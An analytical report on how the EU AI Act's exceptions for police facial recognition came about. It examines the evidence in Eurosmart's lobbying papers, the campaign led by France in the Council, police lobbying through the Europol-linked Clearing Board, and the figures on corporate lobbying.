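Eurosmart's main argument against a ban was that Europe's independent courts and democratic checks made the likelihood of police using these systems for mass surveillance "very low". Civil society groups had already rejected this view. In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), 53 organisations argued that RBI destroys anonymity in public and undermines the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The copy published by AlgorithmWatch lists groups of people in Europe who had already experienced biometric surveillance, including football fans, schoolchildren, commuters and visitors to LGBTQ+ bars. EDRi said in January 2023 that police, other authorities or companies had used RBI in most EU countries.

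These examples undermine the claim that misuse is unlikely, although some may involve companies or schools, which the Commission's ban on police use would not have covered. Eurosmart took misuse to mean police breaking the rules, but the EU's data protection authorities objected to lawful use as well. Computer Weekly quotes the heads of the two EU data protection bodies, Andrea Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that RBI in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". Courts can punish an officer who adds a journalist to a watchlist, but that does not resolve this objection, because a camera has to scan the whole crowd to recognise a suspect even when police follow the rules.

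Two days after the Commission proposed the Act, Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, regretted that the Commission had not followed earlier calls for a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public places, according to Pingen (2021), in *EDPS Comments on Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*. In September 2023, the month of Eurosmart's second paper on the amendments, more than 100 groups and advocates asked for tighter limits on the police, border authorities and security services, according to Biometric Update's *Civil society groups want broader restrictions on biometrics use in AI Act*.

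Eurosmart complained of a double standard. It wrote that search engines and phone makers can also track and identify people, yet nobody had proposed to ban them and their tracking had caused no comparable debate. Phones can indeed reveal as much about a person's movements as cameras do. But the claim about debate was wrong, since the EU has required websites to get consent for most tracking cookies for over a decade. Phone tracking is also easier to avoid than facial recognition, because people can leave a phone at home.

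Eurosmart also argued that banning a technology because of what someone might do with it would set a dangerous precedent. It reasoned that innovation creates wealth, and that democracy "only exists where there is wealth to share". This was its weakest argument. Parliament wanted to prohibit certain uses of face recognition, and the same algorithms could still have been used to check passports and unlock phones. Such a ban seems unlikely to have reduced Europe's wealth enough to endanger its democracy.

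Xabier Lareo, an official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave a more direct answer in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*, where he compared some uses of biometrics to research on human embryos, which societies may refuse to allow despite its possible benefits. He said that lawmakers should ask whether remote biometric identification is necessary and proportionate before they ask how accurate it is. He doubted that it is necessary, saying that European police already do well and crime is fairly low. The point about crime is less convincing, because a low crime rate does not help the police find a particular abducted child, and finding missing children was among the uses that Eurosmart wanted to keep.

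### How good was Eurosmart's evidence?

If necessity must be shown first, the industry needed evidence that live recognition solves cases other methods do not. Eurosmart gave two figures in 2022, but neither measures live recognition.

It said that biometric identification had produced 138,000 matches that solved cases in France. The footnote links to the French Wikipedia article on the national DNA database. Those matches came from comparing genetic samples, not faces captured on camera.

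The other figure came from INTERPOL, which Eurosmart said had identified 1,500 people through facial recognition. INTERPOL's system searches stored images that police forces submit, so it does not scan passers-by. Eurosmart also got the date wrong in 2022, when it wrote that INTERPOL had identified these people "by the end of 2016". In its 2023 paper, Eurosmart correctly dated the system's launch to the end of 2016 and used the same total to defend post RBI.

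The INTERPOL figure is more relevant there, but it leaves out how many searches INTERPOL ran, how many innocent people the system suggested, and how many of the images came from cameras in public places. It also doesn't show that a court would have refused or delayed any of the searches. INTERPOL had bought its face recognition system from IDEMIA, and Eurosmart did not mention this in either paper.

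## Why did the final law keep exceptions for the police?

The member states' governments wanted to let police use live facial recognition in some cases, and the Act could not pass without the Council's agreement. Of the three institutions, only Parliament supported a full ban. Internal Council documents show that France led the governments' campaign, while police officers lobbied governments through a little-known group linked to Europol. IDEMIA's trade associations wanted much the same result, so it is hard to tell whether they contributed to the outcome.

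### Which of Eurosmart's requests became law?

The table compares Eurosmart's requests from 2022 and 2023 with the Act's text in the Official Journal. The association made these requests, not IDEMIA itself.

| Eurosmart's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Commission's three exceptions for live police use | Keeps all three, but with 16 kinds of crime instead of 32 and more safeguards | Partly met |
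| Remove Parliament's limits on post RBI | No ban; police need approval for targeted searches, but not to identify a potential suspect for the first time | Partly met |
| Drop the ban on exporting RBI systems | No export ban | Met |
| Treat "one-to-several" matching as verification | Defines verification as "one-to-one", but does not count a system as RBI if people actively take part | Partly met |
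| Build a limit on the size of the watchlist into each system | No such limit, though each approval for live use must restrict whom police look for | Refused |
| Make governments notify the Commission before setting up a system and report every year, and let the Commission judge whether it is legal | Governments notify the Commission of their laws and national authorities send it annual reports, but it does not approve systems | Partly met |

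Eurosmart lost the argument over the word "verification" but got most of the practical benefit. A traveller who walks up to an airport gate actively takes part, so the gate does not count as remote biometric identification even if it searches 20,000 templates.

These matches do not prove that Eurosmart influenced the law. The Commission included the three exceptions in its April 2021 proposal, three months before Eurosmart's first known comments on the Act. The Council's December 2022 text had no export ban and did not require approval for post RBI. If Parliament had simply given way to the Council, Eurosmart would have got both results without commenting on the Act.

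Lawmakers adopted neither of Eurosmart's own additions to the Commission's proposal, the built-in limit on watchlists and the Commission's power to judge each system. This suggests that Eurosmart had little power to get its own ideas into the text. But it had offered both as concessions to save the exceptions, so its members may not have minded the rejection.

### What governments asked for in private

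The best evidence of pressure on the text comes from *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe. It draws on more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, and on interviews with people who attended the negotiations.

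France's firmest demand was that the Act exclude security and defence. On 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Council agreed its position, the French representative told Coreper that this exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. A source in Parliament who took part in the negotiations called this one of the toughest battles and said, "we lost it".

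Statewatch's *Automating Authority* explains that the exclusion depends on why a system is used, not on who uses it. It therefore covers police, intelligence services and private companies doing such work for them, so suppliers also benefit. However, the documented demand for the exclusion came from governments.

The AI Act excludes national security, so until a court rules otherwise, police who invoke it do not need the approval or registration that the Act otherwise requires. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now "freely" target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance if they had national security concerns, but this overstates the exclusion because human rights law and national law still apply. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with EU Court of Justice rulings that private companies involved in national security remain subject to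 EU law.

France also wanted police to be able to search for people by visible signs of their religion or politics. In a document of 24 November 2023, it gave the example of a badge worn by someone involved in violent extremism. The request concerned biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups without necessarily identifying them. An officer could combine this with biometric identification by first filtering footage for the badge and then matching the wearer's face with a database.

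The governments had less success with the list of crimes that would justify a live search for a suspect. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a wider list, and several states wanted to add dozens of crimes. The final list is half as long as the Commission's.

Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones at the same meeting. The Act's recitals leave prisons and border control areas out of the definition of publicly accessible places, which gave Greece much of what it wanted.

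The final negotiating session began on 6 December 2023. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it negotiated for the governments. It wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024 and before Hungary took over the presidency that July. An official who was there recalled that negotiators spent a day and a half in one room and turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks.

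The same official said they had at least secured a requirement for an independent national authority to authorise "every product". The final text, however, requires approval only for particular uses of a system.

Parliament's weaker position is a better explanation for why the exceptions survived than the negotiators' exhaustion. The governments would not accept a full ban, and Parliament could have insisted on one only by putting the whole Act at risk. Exhaustion may explain some of the Act's loose wording, but negotiators on both sides were tired, so it does less to explain why Parliament gave way.

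### Will the exceptions matter in practice?

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exceptions to have little impact. He told Investigate Europe that an exception to a ban does not make something legal, because national laws and constitutions still protect fundamental rights. The Act's rules for live cameras support his view, since each exception depends on a national law.

Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has less faith in national safeguards. She points out that oversight usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated. The people affected are also often in a weak position to complain, or do not trust the authorities to take a complaint seriously.

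In April 2025, Statewatch reported that Sweden and the Czech Republic were planning such laws. The Czech proposal concerned facial recognition at airports, and critics said that the interior ministry was trying to get around the Act. If many countries pass them, Ekker's prediction will look too optimistic, although courts could still strike down individual laws.

Governments have continued to press the Commission on the details of the Act. Ireland led a letter, backed by 23 member states, asking the Commission to make sure that its guidelines on the Act would not undermine law enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*). The letter mentioned biometric identification. According to Statewatch, Ireland has opted out of the ban on live police use, so it was seeking flexibility under rules that only partly bind it.

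### How the police lobbied

Police forces have no formal role in negotiating EU laws, but in May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention called for specific exemptions for police in the AI Act. Statewatch describes this declaration as the public part of a broader, secret effort.

Much of that effort went through the European Clearing Board, an informal body that national police officials set up in 2020 to guide Europol's Innovation Lab. The board had a strategic group on AI, which France and the Netherlands were co-leading in 2023. The group met at least 19 times between the Commission's proposal and the Act's adoption, and the Act was on the agenda at all but one meeting.

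The agendas show that the group followed the negotiations closely. In March 2022, it was drafting a two-page statement of the police position while a Council working party prepared to discuss the articles on law enforcement. A year later, the group examined parliamentary amendments that would remove the exceptions for live RBI. In June 2023, it discussed how Parliament's text affected its own position paper.

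According to a planning document from February 2023, the group had "triggered important changes in the Council position". It listed changes concerning remote biometrics, the Act's definitions, the treatment of fingerprinting and exceptions to the duty to publish which AI systems police use. Statewatch cautions that the documents it obtained cannot confirm this.

The claim is plausible, because the Council had loosened the Commission's exceptions two months earlier. But other people wanted those changes too, which weakens this claim just as it weakens one based on Eurosmart's requests. The document also came from the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which the Innovation Lab hosts. The Hub repeatedly asked for more money and staff, so it had a reason to advertise successes.

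Interior ministries also put pressure on the negotiations. Officials from outside the home affairs field were handling the Act in the Council, and the ministries wanted their concerns heard. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), a note to the governments, reports that justice and home affairs ministers called for a more detailed assessment of how the Act would affect their field in June 2021, seven weeks after the Commission's proposal. It also reports that in September, Slovenia, which then held the presidency, ran a full-day workshop on their concerns.

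In February 2023, the Council's presidency told its internal security committee that governments needed to settle their security positions and present them in other working groups, especially with the trilogues about to start.

The ministries were therefore working on the issue more than a year before Eurosmart published its first detailed defence of the police exceptions in November 2022. They could see for themselves that a ban would restrict the police. A trade association could still have supplied arguments or technical wording, but no known document shows that one did.

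### Was France protecting IDEMIA and Thales?

France had an industrial interest in facial recognition as well as a policing one. In 2019, its digital affairs minister, Cédric O, told *Le Monde* that the country needed to experiment with the technology "so that our manufacturers can make progress". Tréguer's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* cites the remark as evidence that economic motives were there from the start. Tréguer belongs to La Quadrature du Net, a French group that campaigns against facial recognition.

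O made the remark about trials in France, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Shortly before the 2022 presidential election, he acknowledged that the political conditions for using the technology were not right. His comment helps explain why a French government might defend the industry in Brussels, but it is not evidence of what IDEMIA or Thales asked that government to do.

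Tréguer writes that taxpayers fund a significant portion of research and development at IDEMIA and Thales, through French and EU research programmes and a French tax credit, but he gives no amounts for either company. A government that has helped pay for a technology has a reason to want a market for it, but France could have wanted one without any lobbying.

The French police and interior ministry had reasons to oppose Parliament's text whether or not any supplier was French. In judicial investigations, the police are already allowed to use facial recognition to search a criminal records database of nearly 10 million photographs of faces. Parliament's restrictions on post RBI would have limited such searches when the image came from a camera in a public place.

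France used an industrial argument in the negotiations. On 15 November 2023, its delegation warned Coreper that companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role" unless the EU permitted wider use of the technologies. Two months earlier, Eurosmart had argued that an export ban would send buyers to suppliers from countries with weaker privacy rules.

The two arguments are similar, but the link to biometrics companies is weak. Maggiore and colleagues give only one example of a French company whose interests concerned the government: Mistral AI, which develops language models. Moving abroad would not have helped a company sell live facial recognition to European police, because the rules on use would still have applied to those police. Moving could have helped a company escape Parliament's export ban, which was aimed at suppliers based in the EU. France may have had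 that ban in mind, but it did not mention exports in the quoted warning.

Companies and police forces could also meet through the European Association for Biometrics. IDEMIA and Thales are members, and Stop Wapenhandel's *The border-industrial complex* also lists government, police or identification services from five countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, regards the association as an example of close relations between authorities and industry. Shared membership does not show that companies and authorities lobbied together on the Act.

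The Clearing Board is another possible connection. Under its rules, Europol's Innovation Lab should maintain networks of police, researchers and industry to support the board's groups. Statewatch considers this more relevant to groups developing tools than to those working on policy, and its account of the AI group's meetings names no company.

### Were sales meetings also lobbying?

IDEMIA and Thales regularly meet EU agencies to present their products. *From cooperation to complicity*, by the digital rights group Access Now, maps more than 450 companies that attended industry events run by eu-LISA, Frontex (the EU's border and coast guard agency) and Europol. IDEMIA and Thales were among the most frequent attendees.

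At these events, the agencies choose the themes and companies apply to present what they offer. Most presentations concerned technology for "seamless" airport travel, such as RBI and biometric gates, or mobile biometric readers for border patrols. Access Now argues that the events give companies exclusive opportunities to influence policy as well as public spending. But a company's attendance is evidence of selling rather than lobbying, although it could use a demonstration to complain about a proposed law. The agencies also had no vote on the AI Act.

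Some of these contacts also came too late to influence the political deal on the Act. Negotiators reached that deal in December 2023, and Europol held its first such event in 2024. The eu-LISA and Frontex events did overlap with the negotiations. By then IDEMIA and Sopra Steria already had a joint contract with eu-LISA that Biometric Update values at €300 million, so IDEMIA had good commercial reasons to attend.

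To connect these meetings with the Act, a researcher would need minutes or emails showing that a company discussed the biometric rules and that an agency passed its views on to the negotiators.

### How much AI lobbying came from companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published a count of lobbying meetings on AI in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). Members of the European Parliament had declared 1,012 such meetings with 551 different lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Companies accounted for 39% of the meetings and trade associations for another 17%, compared with 13% for civil society groups.

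Google had the most meetings, with 28. The ten most frequent lobbyists also included Microsoft, Meta, Siemens and two of the groups that opposed facial recognition, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. The main text of the report mentions neither IDEMIA nor Thales. The lobbyists at the bottom of the top ten had nine meetings each, so either company could have had up to eight without appearing in the ranking.

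As the negotiations neared their end, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 86%. The group focused on large technology companies, which were mainly fighting rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

These percentages cannot be applied to biometrics companies because they cover all lobbyists together and count a meeting about chatbots the same as one about police cameras. The 2023 report also covered AI in general, so some of the meetings it counted may have had nothing to do with the Act. Nor does a high corporate share of meetings measure lobbying success. Companies and trade associations had accounted for more than half of Parliament's declared meetings on AI, but Parliament still voted for a full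 ban on live facial recognition five months after Schyns collected the data.

The figures also miss many contacts. Most members of Parliament could choose whether to declare a meeting, and their assistants, who often draft amendments, did not have to declare any. The gap is larger for the Council, because its diplomats do not have to disclose meetings with lobbyists and many member states have no register that would reveal them. If IDEMIA or Thales lobbied the French government in Paris, the meeting would not appear in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures.
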